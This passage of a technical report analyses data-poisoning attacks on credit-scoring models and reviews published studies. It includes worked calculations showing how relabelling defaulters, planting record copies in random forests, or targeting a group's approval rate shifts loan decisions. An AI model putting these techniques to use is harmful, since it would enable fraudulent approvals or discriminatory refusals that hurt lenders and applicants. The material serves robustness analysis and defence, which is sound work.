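Give each borrower a label *y* of 1 for "repaid" or 0 for "defaulted". Let *x* be the list of the borrower's features, with a constant 1 at the front, and let *w* be the matching list of weights. The weighted sum *w*·*x* is the log-odds of repayment, and the model's probability of repayment is *r* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*x*)), which is the same as 1 − *p*. Fitting the model means finding the weights at which

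Σ (*y* − *r*) *x* = 0

where the sum runs over all *n* training records. Because of the constant feature, the predicted number of repayers equals the recorded number. If another feature is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, the two numbers also match among homeowners.

Now suppose an attacker changes one label from *y* to *y*′. The sum is off by *x*(*y*′ − *y*), so the weights must move until it is zero again. A small movement Δ*w* changes the probability for record *i* by about *rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)(*xᵢ*·Δ*w*). Adding up these changes over the table and solving for Δ*w* gives

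Δ*w* ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ *x* (*y*′ − *y*)

*H* = (1/*n*) Σ *rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*) *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ

The Hessian, *H*, is a square array with one row and one column per weight. It measures how strongly the training records constrain the weights. *H* is large, and its inverse *H*⁻¹ is small, in directions where borrowers vary a lot and their outcomes are uncertain, so a single label moves the weights little in those directions. Many developers also penalise large weights (regularisation), which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of *H*.

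For an applicant with features *xₜ*,

change in log-odds ≈ (1/*n*) *xₜ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *x* (*y*′ − *y*)

and multiplying by 28.85 gives the change in points. Relabelling a defaulter as a repayer makes *y*′ − *y* equal to 1, which raises the scores of applicants who resemble that defaulter. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, use the same approximation, although their printed formula for the change in weights lacks a minus sign and so points the wrong way.

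Flipping a label pushes the model by *x*(*y*′ − *y*), which doesn't include the model's own estimate for that borrower, so the push is equally strong whether the old label was expected or surprising. Planting a new record pushes the model by *x*(*y*′ − *r*), where *r* is the model's estimated chance of repayment. For borrowers with an estimated 80% chance of repayment, a planted "repaid" record has a fifth of the force of a flip, while a planted "defaulted" record has four fifths. Outsiders who want risky applicants approved need "repaid" records, which cost more to create and also have less effect.

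Deleting a record has a push of (*r* − *y*)*x*, which is again weaker than a flip. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of deletions that would change one prediction by a simple text classifier. The later study by Yang, Xu and Yu found that relabelling could change a prediction with fewer records than deletion, as expected from the formula.

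### Fifty labels in one bin

In this example, a scorecard is built from a table of 10,000 borrowers, 2,000 of whom defaulted, and has a single feature cut into bins. One bin holds 400 repayers and 100 defaulters, or 5% of the table, the smallest share allowed in Poretschkin's scorecards. The odds of repayment in this bin are 4 to 1, so with an offset of 600 its applicants score 640.

If each bin has its own weight, the formula becomes very simple. One flip moves the bin's log-odds by

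1 / (500 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.0125

or 0.36 points, so 50 flips should add 18 points. The true effect is larger. Relabelling 50 of the bin's defaulters, which is 0.5% of the table, leaves 450 repayers and 50 defaulters. The odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1, and the score rises by 28.85 × ln(9/4) = 23.4 points, to 663. The formula falls short because it gives every flip the effect of the first one. As defaulters become scarcer each flip matters more, and the fiftieth adds 0.64 points. One remedy, used for some of the attacks in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), is to flip the most influential label, recalculate, and then choose the next.

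A lender with a cutoff of 660, which means odds of 8 to 1, would now approve everyone in the bin. The model estimates their risk of default at 10%, but the true risk is 20%.

If the attacker scatters the same 50 flips over all 2,000 defaulters, the poisoning rate is still 0.5%, but the table's overall odds rise only from 4 to 4.13, and the average score rises by 0.9 points.

The kind of change matters too. The table shows what 50 altered or added records do to this bin.

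| Change | Repayers | Defaulters | Odds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 50 defaulters relabelled "repaid" | 450 | 50 | 9.00 | +23.4 |
| 50 repayers relabelled "defaulted" | 350 | 150 | 2.33 | −15.6 |
| 50 planted repayers | 450 | 100 | 4.50 | +3.4 |
| 50 planted defaulters | 400 | 150 | 2.67 | −11.7 |

An outsider who could only add records of borrowers who repaid would need 500 of them to reach odds of 9 to 1, ten times as many as an insider who could edit labels would need.

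When defaults are rare, relabelling fewer defaulters as non-defaulters is enough to raise a bin's score by a given amount. In the Give Me Some Credit training data, a bin of the minimum size with an average default rate has 5,250 borrowers and about 351 defaulters. Relabelling 175 of those defaulters, 0.17% of the training records, would raise the bin's score by 21 points.

Scorecards usually give a bin its weight of evidence instead of a separate weight. In the example this leads to the same 23.4 points by another route. The bin starts with 5% of all repayers and 5% of all defaulters, so its weight of evidence is zero. After the flips it is

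ln[(450/8,050) / (50/1,950)] = 0.78

which is worth 22.5 points. The other 0.9 comes from the rise in the table's overall odds. The influence formula misses most of this effect, because it treats the features as fixed and the weight of evidence is itself calculated from the labels. If the lender had carried over the old weight of evidence, the same flips would have raised the bin's score by only about a point.

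In a scorecard with several features, the gain also depends on the feature's fitted weight. If that weight is 0.6, the bin gains roughly 14 points instead of 23. But an attacker can choose defaulters who share several bins with the intended beneficiary, so the beneficiary gains on each of those features.

### Choosing the records as a two-level problem

The bin example assumes that the attacker already knows which records to change. Finding the best ones is harder, because the harm depends on a model that the lender has yet to fit. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

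- The attacker chooses a limited number of poisoned records to make the fitted model do as much harm as possible.
- For any such choice, the lender fits the weights that best match the clean and poisoned records together.

An attacker may want to raise the model's average error on new applicants (an untargeted attack) or cause a wrong decision for one applicant (a targeted attack). Testing every possible set of planted records would require refitting the model for each set, which is infeasible for all but the smallest tables. The attacker can instead use the influence formula to estimate how a small change to a planted record would shift the weights, and so which change would do the most harm. The attacker makes that change, refits the model, and repeats.

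Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed this method and two faster ones. In the fastest, the attacker picks a set of bad weights, then looks for records to plant that would make those weights the best fit to the whole table. To find suitable bad weights, the attacker retrains the model with copies of some test cases added under false labels. On one dataset this approach produced a strong attack in 27 seconds, while the method based on the influence formula took 286 minutes to reach an error rate of 17%.

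The models were linear support vector machines trained on text. Like logistic regression, they classify by a weighted sum, but they fit the weights differently. Adding 3% poisoned records, about 124 emails, raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. Adding 3% to a set of film reviews, or 750 records, raised the error rate from 12% to 29%. The error rates rose this much even though the defender had used an anomaly detector to discard 5% of each class before training.

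The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training method and the test cases. Knowing the test cases helped but was not essential. The two faster attacks on the spam filter produced error rates of 22.6% and 23.7% with that knowledge, and 16.5% and 19.0% without it.

For logistic regression and support vector machines, Koh and colleagues also proved that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned records, one with each label, repeated as often as necessary. The proof assumes that any blend of two permitted records is also permitted. Credit tables don't meet this condition because some fields, such as whether an applicant rents or owns a home, have no intermediate values. An attacker might therefore need more than two distinct records.

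The results on text probably overstate the danger to a scorecard. The spam filter had 5,116 features and only 4,137 clean training emails, whereas Give Me Some Credit has 10 features and 105,000 training records. When a model has more features than training records, the data do not determine some combinations of weights. Only regularisation constrains those combinations, so an attacker can change them with little poisoned data. This cannot be the only reason the attacks worked better on text, because they were less effective on an image dataset that also had more features than records.

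Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning more damaging, even though it increases *H* and so reduces the effect of each record. A heavily regularised model is less able than a flexible one to fit a few strange records without changing much elsewhere.

Attackers who only change labels have fewer options. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 10% of the labels on handwritten digits lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and flipping 20% lowered it by 7.1 points. Both drops are much smaller than the damage from 3% of designed records in the text experiments, although the data and models differ.

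Label flips do more damage when the attacker chooses them carefully. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive a rule for choosing flips during training. At each step, the attacker calculates how far each possible flip would push the weights in the wrong direction, then makes the flips with the largest effect. On image data, flipping 5% of the labels this way could reduce accuracy or make training unstable. For the same total number of flips, an attacker with access to more records could do more damage than one allowed to change a larger share of fewer records. At a bank, someone who can edit the whole table would therefore have an advantage over someone who handles one branch's loans. But the attacker in this study chooses new flips at every training step, which is impossible if the lender fits its scorecard once to a fixed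 table.

### An early attack on loan data

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied the two-level approach to Lending Club loans. Their model was a linear regression that predicted each loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default. They used 1,400 records sampled from 887,383 loans and trained the model on a third of those records. They tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. Only the lowest rate is small, at about 19 planted records.

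The errors below are mean squared errors for LASSO, a form of linear regression that can set the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Interest rates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Attack | 12% poisoned | 16% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method adapted from earlier work on classification | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Best new method in the same comparison | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

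After taking square roots, we get a typical error at a 20% poisoning rate of about 0.16 with the older method and 0.19 with the new one. The attacks did far more harm on house prices, where the error reached 0.369 at a poisoning rate of 12%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data were harder to poison because they did not follow a straight line. The model's error was already high before the attack, and attackers could not place poisoned records as far from the honest ones.

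Two of their results matter for an attacker with limited knowledge. Poison designed on a substitute sample of loans did as much damage as poison designed on the real training data, or slightly more. A crude statistical method also worked well. It draws records that resemble the training data, pushes their features to extreme values and gives each one the most misleading outcome. Against LASSO on loan data, it beat their best optimised attack by 11% and took a fraction of a second instead of 160 seconds.

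These results apply only partly to scorecards. On other data, much of the new attacks' advantage came from adjusting the planted records' outcomes as well as their features, but a default label has only two possible values. The loan data also included the amount of principal already repaid as a feature, which no lender knows when it sets the interest rate. Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence that repeatedly leaves out the worst-fitting records.

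### The fewest flips that change one decision

An applicant who wants a loan only needs to change the model's decision on their own application, so the relevant number is the fewest training labels that would have to change for the lender to approve it.

Yang, Xu and Yu use the influence formula to estimate which training labels would have to be flipped to change an applicant's decision. They calculate how much each flip would change the applicant's predicted probability, sort the flips by the size of that change, and add up the changes until the predicted probability crosses the cutoff. Then they relabel those records and retrain the model to check whether the decision changes. For a loan-default dataset from the data-science site Kaggle, the search took 64 milliseconds per applicant on a laptop processor.

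The method found a set of label flips for 61% of applicants, and retraining changed the decision for 49%. The study's loan data therefore don't support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction".

The approximation explains some of the failures. In the bin example, it predicts a fall of 18 points when 50 repayers become defaulters, but the real fall is 15.6, so a set of records that seems just large enough may be too small. It can also miss sets that would work. A small change in log-odds changes the probability of repayment about five times as much for an applicant at 50% as for one at 95%, but if the applicant starts at 95%, the method uses the smaller effect for the whole fall.

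*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows that the lender uses a linear classifier, but not how the lender trains it. The paper proves that finding the minimum number of label flips needed to change a target's classification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every training table. The proof turns a network into a training table, with one record for each point and one for each link. To change the target's classification with the fewest flips, the attacker has to find the smallest set of points that touches every link, a classic hard problem.

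Since the exact answer is out of reach for large tables, Gupta and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound:

- For the lower bound, they split the table into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results.
- For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the desired label until the copies outnumber the real records. They train a classifier on this enlarged table and count how many of the real records it gets wrong. Relabelling those records would make the whole table agree with a classifier that gives the target the desired outcome.

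They tested on the same Kaggle loan data, with 11,200 training records and 2,800 test applicants, and ran Yang and colleagues' method for comparison.

| Result on the loan data | Upper-bound method of Gupta and colleagues | Relabelling method of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for whom it found a set of flips | 100% | 60% |
| Average number of flips | 3,548 (32% of records) | 42 (0.4% of records) |
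| Desired outcome after retraining | 93% | 46% |

The average lower bound was 111 flips, or 1% of the records. Gupta and colleagues define the minimum as the fewest flips that allow a linear classifier to give the target the desired outcome and also agree with *every* label in the altered table. Any record that a linear model would misclassify without an attack therefore counts as a label the attacker must change. For this reason, the range of 1% to 32% should not be read as the share of labels needed to change a loan decision.

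Suppose every bin in the 10,000-borrower table has more repayers than defaulters, and the lender refuses applicants only when default is more likely than repayment. An attacker wants the lender to refuse people in the bin with 400 repayers and 100 defaulters. Relabelling 151 repayers, or 1.5% of the table, is enough, since it leaves 249 repayers and 251 defaulters. Under the definition of Gupta and colleagues, the attacker must relabel all 400 repayers in the bin, plus the 1,900 defaulters in other bins who the model wrongly predicts will repay. The total is 2,300, or 23% of the table. Even if the model already gave the target the desired outcome, the definition would require 2,000 changes.

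Credit data contain many such records, because plenty of borrowers with good features default and plenty with poor features repay. This probably explains much of why the loan table had the highest upper bound of the 15 datasets, as a share of its records. A lender should not treat the lower bound as a safety guarantee either, since it comes from the same definition. The other method needed an average of 42 flips for the applicants it solved, well below the average lower bound of 111. The two averages cover different applicants, so they don't prove that the bound fails for any particular person, but we would expect a gap like this if it did.

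The relabelling result is the most useful one for a lender, even though the method looks weaker. For nearly half of the applicants, relabelling some of the 11,200 training records changed the decision. This took 42 records on average, but the number varied widely (standard deviation 89), and some applicants needed far more. The attacker also had to know the lender's model and training data. Where the search found no set of records that would change the decision, one may still exist.

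A small upper bound on the number of records to relabel can make an attack look easier than it is. On Census Income, a table about people's earnings, the average bound was 2,542 of 80,136 records, or 3%. When Gupta and colleagues relabelled those records and retrained the classifier, only a third of the targets received the desired outcome. Their bound guarantees that a suitable linear classifier exists, but ordinary training may produce a different one.

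All these tests also classify people at a fixed threshold, and a real lender's cutoff can greatly reduce the number of flips an attack needs. In the example bin, with a cutoff of 660, it takes 45 flips to turn a refusal into an approval.

### Changing one group's approval rate

An attacker can also aim at a group, to get its members refused or to make the lender appear to discriminate. Researchers usually measure the result with the parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

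parity gap = |approval rate of group A − approval rate of group B|

A second measure, the opportunity gap, makes the same comparison only among people who would repay.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) designed two such attacks in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* and tested them on German Credit, with groups defined by gender. In the "anchoring" attack, the attacker picks a real borrower and plants records with the same features and group but the opposite label. Planting favourable labels in one group and unfavourable labels in the other widens the gap between their predictions. The other attack uses the two-level method to maximise a combination of the model's prediction error and the covariance between gender and distance from the decision boundary. The covariance term leads the attacker to make the score depend more on gender.

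In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) start with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies a separate probability for each feature. Their attacker plants records in which every member of one group has label 1 and every member of the other has label 0. To choose the features, the attacker trains a substitute model, finds real people whose predictions do not yet follow this pattern, and copies their records with the desired label. Chan and Tong prove that with enough planted records, naive Bayes will classify people by group alone.

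The proof can require a very large number of planted records. The German Credit training data have 800 records, 255 of them in the smaller group. In the clean data, membership of that group is 1.35 times as common among people with label 1 as among people with label 0. The proof requires this ratio to grow without limit, but planting 40 records, split equally between the groups, raises it only to 1.56.

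Chan and Tong also tested logistic regression. For the results they tabulated, they added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, a poisoning rate of 50%. For each attack, they generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records and kept the best.

| Attack on logistic regression, German Credit, 50% poisoned | Change in parity gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random anchoring, set chosen for accuracy | −0.013 | +0.025 |
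| Random anchoring, set chosen for unfairness | +0.372 | −0.065 |
| New attack of Chan and Tong | +0.782 | −0.235 |

With 200 test applicants, the parity gap has a standard error of about 0.07, so only the second and third changes are distinguishable from zero. The new attack almost completely separates the groups, but a lender would surely notice a loss of 23.5 percentage points in accuracy. Although the abstract describes adding "a small fraction" of adversarial records, these figures do not cover rates of 5% or less.

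Chan and Tong also seem to have the labels reversed. They treat label 1 as the favourable outcome and call the group that has it more often "advantaged". But only 29.9% of the German Credit training records have label 1, which matches the dataset's 30% default rate rather than its 70% repayment rate. If label 1 means default, the "advantaged" group is the one with more recorded defaults, and the attack causes its members to be refused credit. The parity gap would be the same size, but the attack would harm the "advantaged" group instead of the other one.

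If a logistic regression includes group membership as a feature and is fitted without regularisation, its average predicted default rate for a group's training records must equal the group's recorded default rate. This is true however many other features the model has. Assuming that label 1 means default, the group of 255 has a default rate of 36.5%. Relabelling eight of its defaulters (1% of the table) as repaid would lower its average predicted default rate to 33.3%. Relabelling 40 (5% of the table) would lower it to 20.8%. The other group's average would not change.

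The number of additional approvals depends on how many people score just below the cutoff. Smaller groups are easier to move, because each flip changes the group's average by one divided by its size. If the lender leaves group membership out of the model, the attacker has to use features that are more common in the group, such as a particular occupation or type of housing, which also changes the scores of everyone else who shares those features.

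## Random forests and boosted trees

In a logistic regression, every training record affects every weight, but in a decision tree, a record counts only in the groups it passes through on its way to a leaf. A false record can change the average outcome in its leaf, which affects only the applicants who end up there. It can also change a split higher in the tree, which sends other applicants to different leaves.

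### What one record does to a tree

To choose a split, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the pair that best separates defaulters from repayers. Many implementations measure how mixed a group is by its entropy. For a group with default rate *d*,

entropy = −*d* log₂ *d* − (1 − *d*) log₂(1 − *d*)

which is 1 when half the group defaults and 0 when everyone has the same outcome. The gain of a split is the group's entropy minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their size.

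In a small group of records, changing one label can greatly change a split's gain. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives an example with 11 records in which the best split has a gain of 0.16. Flipping one label can lower this to 0.05 or raise it to 0.44, depending on the record's label and its side of the split.

In a group of *n* records, relabelling one repayer as a defaulter changes a split's gain by about

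(1/*n*) × (log₂ of the odds in the whole group − log₂ of the odds on the record's side)

where the odds are those of repayment. The algorithm picks the split with the highest gain, so a flip matters only if it reverses the order of the best split and the runner-up. The first term is the same for both splits. Suppose the odds on the record's side are four times as high under one split as under the other. Each flip then moves the comparison by 2/*n*. If the best split leads by 0.002, reversing the order at the top of a tree grown on the 105,000 training rows of Give Me Some Credit takes about 105 flips, or 0.1% of the rows. In a group of 500 borrowers further down, one flip is enough. Calzavara and colleagues make the same point without the formula: one flip rarely changes the first split but often changes a deep one, so most of the tree survives.

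When two splits are almost equally good, swapping one for the other barely changes the tree's average error but can change the decisions for many applicants.

A leaf's estimate is the default rate among its training records, so flipping one label in a leaf of *n* records moves the estimate by 1/*n*. If 5 of a leaf's 50 records are defaults, relabelling one of them as repaid lowers the estimate from 10% to 8% and raises the score from 663 to 670. If a leaf's only record is a default, relabelling it lowers the estimate from 100% to 0%.

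### One false copy in a random forest

For each tree, a random forest draws *n* records at random from the *n* in the table, returning each record to the pool before the next draw. This is called bootstrap sampling, and averaging the resulting trees is called bagging. The chance that a particular record never comes up is

(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

so each record takes part in about 63% of the trees.

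Suppose an attacker adds one copy of an applicant's record with the wrong label, and the lender grows each tree until every leaf contains only one outcome. The applicant and the copy have identical features, so in any tree trained on the copy, the applicant lands in the copy's leaf and gets the wrong label. Each tree trains on a random sample of the records, and the copy is in the samples of about 63 trees out of 100. The chance that it decides 50 or fewer of the 100 votes is below 1%. In a test on 30 general tables, where one copy made up between 0.04% and about 0.2% of the records, Alparslan changed 98.7% of a forest's correct decisions this way. In every exception, the table also contained a genuine record with the same features and the true label.

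A lender's cutoff is usually much stricter than a majority vote, so refusals are easier to cause than approvals. A "defaulted" copy raises the applicant's estimated risk to at least 63%, which no lender would accept. A "repaid" copy only removes the risk in the trees that contain it. The table shows the effect on an applicant with a 30% estimated risk, assuming the trees without a copy give the same estimate as before.

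| "Repaid" copies planted | Trees without a copy | Estimated risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 624 |
| 1 | 37% | 11% | 660 |
| 2 | 14% | 4% | 691 |

With a cutoff of 680, the applicant needs two copies. Both attacks require the attacker to know every feature value the applicant will have on the day of the application. That is easiest for an insider or for someone preparing their own application.

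A minimum leaf size limits the effect of a false label. If every leaf must hold at least 50 records and the splits stay the same, one false label changes a leaf's default rate by at most 2 percentage points. Some trees draw the false record twice and others not at all, but each tree draws it once on average, so the limit holds for the whole forest. The applicant's estimated risk falls at most from 30% to 28%, so the lender still refuses the loan.

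The attacker can respond by planting more copies. About 50 identical records, only 0.05% of the training rows in Give Me Some Credit, can fill a leaf by themselves. Poretschkin's scorecards, by comparison, require 5,250 records per bin.

### Choosing the flips that hurt a forest most

The gradient methods that work on logistic regression don't work on trees, because a small change in a record usually has no effect but can abruptly change a split. Calzavara and colleagues use trial and error instead. Their attacker, who knows the training data and all the model's settings, tries flipping each record's label in turn, retrains, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most, and repeats. With 5,000 records and 500 flips, this could mean growing 2.5 million trees. Their attack, Timber, saves time by regrowing only the branch that each flip would alter. On a table of 4,601 emails, this cut the running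 time from almost seven hours to just over three.

They tested random forests on four public tabular datasets, none of them about credit, at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. The results below are for 10%, twice the rate this report counts as small.

| Dataset | Records | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 6,598 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
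| Wine | 6,497 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Spambase (emails) | 4,601 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 569 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Much of the damage occurs because the attacker flipped labels in only one class. In Musk2 that class makes up 15% of the records, so flipping 10% of the table relabels about two thirds of the class. The forest then misses most of the class, but accuracy stays at 0.88 because the other class is much larger. The same attack on the defaulters in Give Me Some Credit could not reach 10%, because that would require flipping 10,500 training rows and only 7,018 borrowers defaulted.

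These forests were also easier to poison than most. They had 7 to 15 trees and no bootstrap sampling, so every false label reached every tree. Even so, the choice of records made a large difference. Calzavara and colleagues also tried random flips but left them out of the results because the flips had so little effect at these rates. On Musk2, a simpler method that did not use the model lowered F1 to 0.49, while a faster variant of Timber lowered it to 0.34.

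Timber doesn't carry over to boosted trees because each tree depends on the errors of the ones before it. A flipped label can therefore alter the whole sequence, and regrowing one branch is no longer enough. Calzavara and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### How boosted trees respond to false labels

*Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes a LightGBM default model in which each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left behind. As before, *y* is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", and *r* is now the model's current estimate of the chance of repayment. In XGBoost and LightGBM, a leaf of the next tree adds this amount to the log-odds of everyone in it:

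leaf value = η × Σ (*y* − *r*) / (Σ *r*(1 − *r*) + λ)

The sums run over the training records in the leaf. The learning rate, η, sets how much of the error each tree corrects, and λ is the regularisation parameter.

Suppose the bin of 400 repayers and 100 defaulters from the logistic-regression example is a leaf, the model starts from an 80% estimate of repayment, η is 0.1 and λ is 1. If an attacker relabels 50 of the defaulters as repayers, the errors add up to 50 and the leaf value is 0.1 × 50/81, which adds 1.8 points to each borrower's score. Each later tree corrects part of the remaining error, and after a few dozen trees the borrowers have gained almost the same 23 points as in the scorecard. A lower learning rate spreads this gain over more trees and reduces the total only if training stops early.

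Regularisation matters most for isolated records. If a leaf's only record is a false "repaid" one that the model had given a 10% chance of repayment, a single tree would raise the score by 29 points without regularisation, but by only 2.4 points with λ at 1. The same regularisation makes almost no difference for the 500 borrowers above.

Minimum leaf sizes also prevent a leaf from containing only one record. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) sets a minimum of 100 records per leaf and a learning rate of 0.02 for its LightGBM model, partly to avoid fitting rare patterns. A handful of planted borrowers is such a pattern. In a leaf of 100 borrowers with 10 defaulters, relabelling one defaulter as repaid eventually raises the score by about 3 points. XGBoost's default rule instead requires Σ *r*(1 − *r*) over the records in a leaf to be at least 1, where *r* is the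 predicted chance of repayment. A leaf therefore needs at least four records if that chance is 50% for each, but 12 if it is 10% or 90%.

A monotonic constraint forces the estimated risk to move in one direction as a feature rises. If a lender applies one to late payments, the algorithm rejects any split that would give a borrower with five late payments a better score than an otherwise identical borrower with four. An attacker who plants "repaid" records at five late payments can then raise the score there only to the level at four, unless the attacker also outweighs the honest records at four. The constraint doesn't help with features that have no natural direction, such as the purpose of the loan. It also doesn't stop poison that pushes the score in the expected direction, such as planted "defaulted" records among people with many late payments.

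### Why boosting may chase errors that bagging dilutes

After the first few trees, a boosted model fits most correctly labelled records fairly well. If it gives a group of borrowers a 90% chance of repayment, a borrower who repaid has an error of 0.1 if labelled correctly and −0.9 if relabelled as a defaulter. Later trees reduce the total error most by separating the records with large errors from the rest, so they may fit the false labels.

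AdaBoost, an older boosting method, goes further by giving misclassified records more weight. If each tree gets 30% of the weighted records wrong, it multiplies the weight of a record it misclassifies by 2.3 relative to one it gets right. After ten trees, a record that every tree misclassified has almost 4,800 times the weight of one that every tree got right. In the formula for XGBoost and LightGBM, the error of one record cannot exceed 1.

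Each tree in a random forest is trained without using the other trees' errors. A false record is missing from about 37% of the trees, and in the rest it shares leaves with different records, so it affects an applicant who resembles it in only some trees. If the record exactly copies the applicant's features, this protection disappears, because the two share a leaf in every tree trained on the record.

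Real defaults in credit data also limit how closely boosting can fit false labels. Some borrowers with a 90% chance of repayment do default, and they have the same error of −0.9 as repayers mislabelled as defaulters. If the false labels are scattered at random, no feature separates them from these real defaults, and a tree with large leaves cannot isolate them. The false records are much easier to fit if the attacker gives them something in common.

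Experiments with random label errors don't consistently show that forests are more robust than boosted trees. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) found that boosted trees were naturally robust, particularly when errors were equally likely in each direction, and that early stopping helped. *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020), a benchmark motivated by fraud detection, disputes an earlier claim that forests withstand wrong labels and recommends forests for data with trustworthy labels.

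### Forests, boosting and linear models under random flips

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, compared ten models on 8,054 malicious Windows programs from seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels at random within each family, so they did not test rates of 5% or less. The random forest's accuracy started at about 98% and fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. A standard gradient boosting machine was robust, but XGBoost was only slightly more robust than the forest, and LightGBM behaved almost exactly like XGBoost.

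The difference between the three boosting methods might come from their default settings, since boosting itself can't explain it when all three add trees in sequence. The common scikit-learn version of gradient boosting limits its trees to three levels, while XGBoost allows six levels and LightGBM allows 31 leaves, so the latter two can fit individual records more closely. This is a guess, because Bhargava and Stamp don't vary the settings.

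The forest's straight-line decline is also surprising, since averaging should cancel most random errors at first. One possible explanation is that the table contains near-identical programs. If a test program has one close twin in the training data, a fully grown forest will usually repeat the twin's label, so flipping 20% of the labels makes about 20% of such cases wrong. (The paper's introduction says that the flips were in the test set, but a support vector machine kept its accuracy until more than 60% of labels were wrong, which would be impossible with false test labels.)

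Forests look far better in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which also flipped labels at random. It used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and model | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
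| Digits, logistic regression | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Digits, random forest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Clothing, random forest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The forest's accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. Each figure comes from a single random seed. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of the forest's accuracy on digits is about half a point, so the differences between its results mean little. The gap between the forest and the linear models is much larger than this error. The study didn't test boosting.

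Two properties of this image data favour the forest over the linear models. With ten classes, the trees' wrong votes are spread over nine alternatives, whereas in a credit model they all go to the one other class. The linear models also fit 784 pixel values from only 8,000 images, which probably makes them, like Koh and colleagues' spam filter, easier to poison than a scorecard.

### Forests and boosting on fraud data

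Fraud detection is closer to lending, because in both the attacker usually cannot write labels directly. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a criminal who steals from 30 bank customers over eight weeks, using real legitimate transfers from a bank and synthetic frauds. The criminal tests each planned transfer on a home-made XGBoost model and submits only those it does not flag. If the bank's model also misses the fraud, the transfer enters the next training set labelled as legitimate, which makes later frauds easier. A fraudulent borrower who keeps paying until the performance window closes similarly gets a false "repaid" label.

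The poisoned transfers made up about 0.01% to 0.04% of the data. The table shows the average amount stolen when the criminal used the greediest strategy and the bank retrained every two weeks with no special defence.

| What the criminal knows | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the bank's model | €65,107 | €264,530 | €238,913 |
| Part of the system | €105,473 | €190,480 | €371,697 |
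| Everything | €347,093 | €468,046 | €871,092 |

With two more cautious strategies, losses were also smaller with the forest than with XGBoost, however much the criminal knew about the model. But these losses combine the effects of evasion and poisoning, because a model that catches the first fraud is never trained on it. The weekly growth in theft reflects the effect of poisoning a little more closely. When the criminal knew nothing about the model, weekly growth was 23–40% against the forest and 78–97% against XGBoost.

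The test was probably also unfair to XGBoost. Unless the criminal knew everything, the criminal's own model was also an XGBoost model, so frauds that passed it may have been more likely to get past the same kind of model at the bank. When the criminal had an exact copy of the bank's model, XGBoost's losses under the greediest strategy were 1.3 times the forest's, down from four times. The models also used different features. The forest had 40 trees of at most five levels, so no tree had more than 32 leaves and a single transfer could not determine a leaf's prediction, as it could in a fully grown forest.

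Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, compared a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost on credit card payments from 2013. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training records and 15% of the legitimate ones. Nearly all card payments are legitimate, so the overall rate is close to 15%, or 10% if they balanced the two classes first. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between catching frauds and raising false alarms across all cutoffs. They rated the forest most robust, with a score of 0.89 under a backdoor attack, and AdaBoost most vulnerable, with 0.62 under carefully chosen label flips. They also found that chosen flips did the most damage overall, so the gap reflects the attacks as well as the models.

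### Why the rankings conflict

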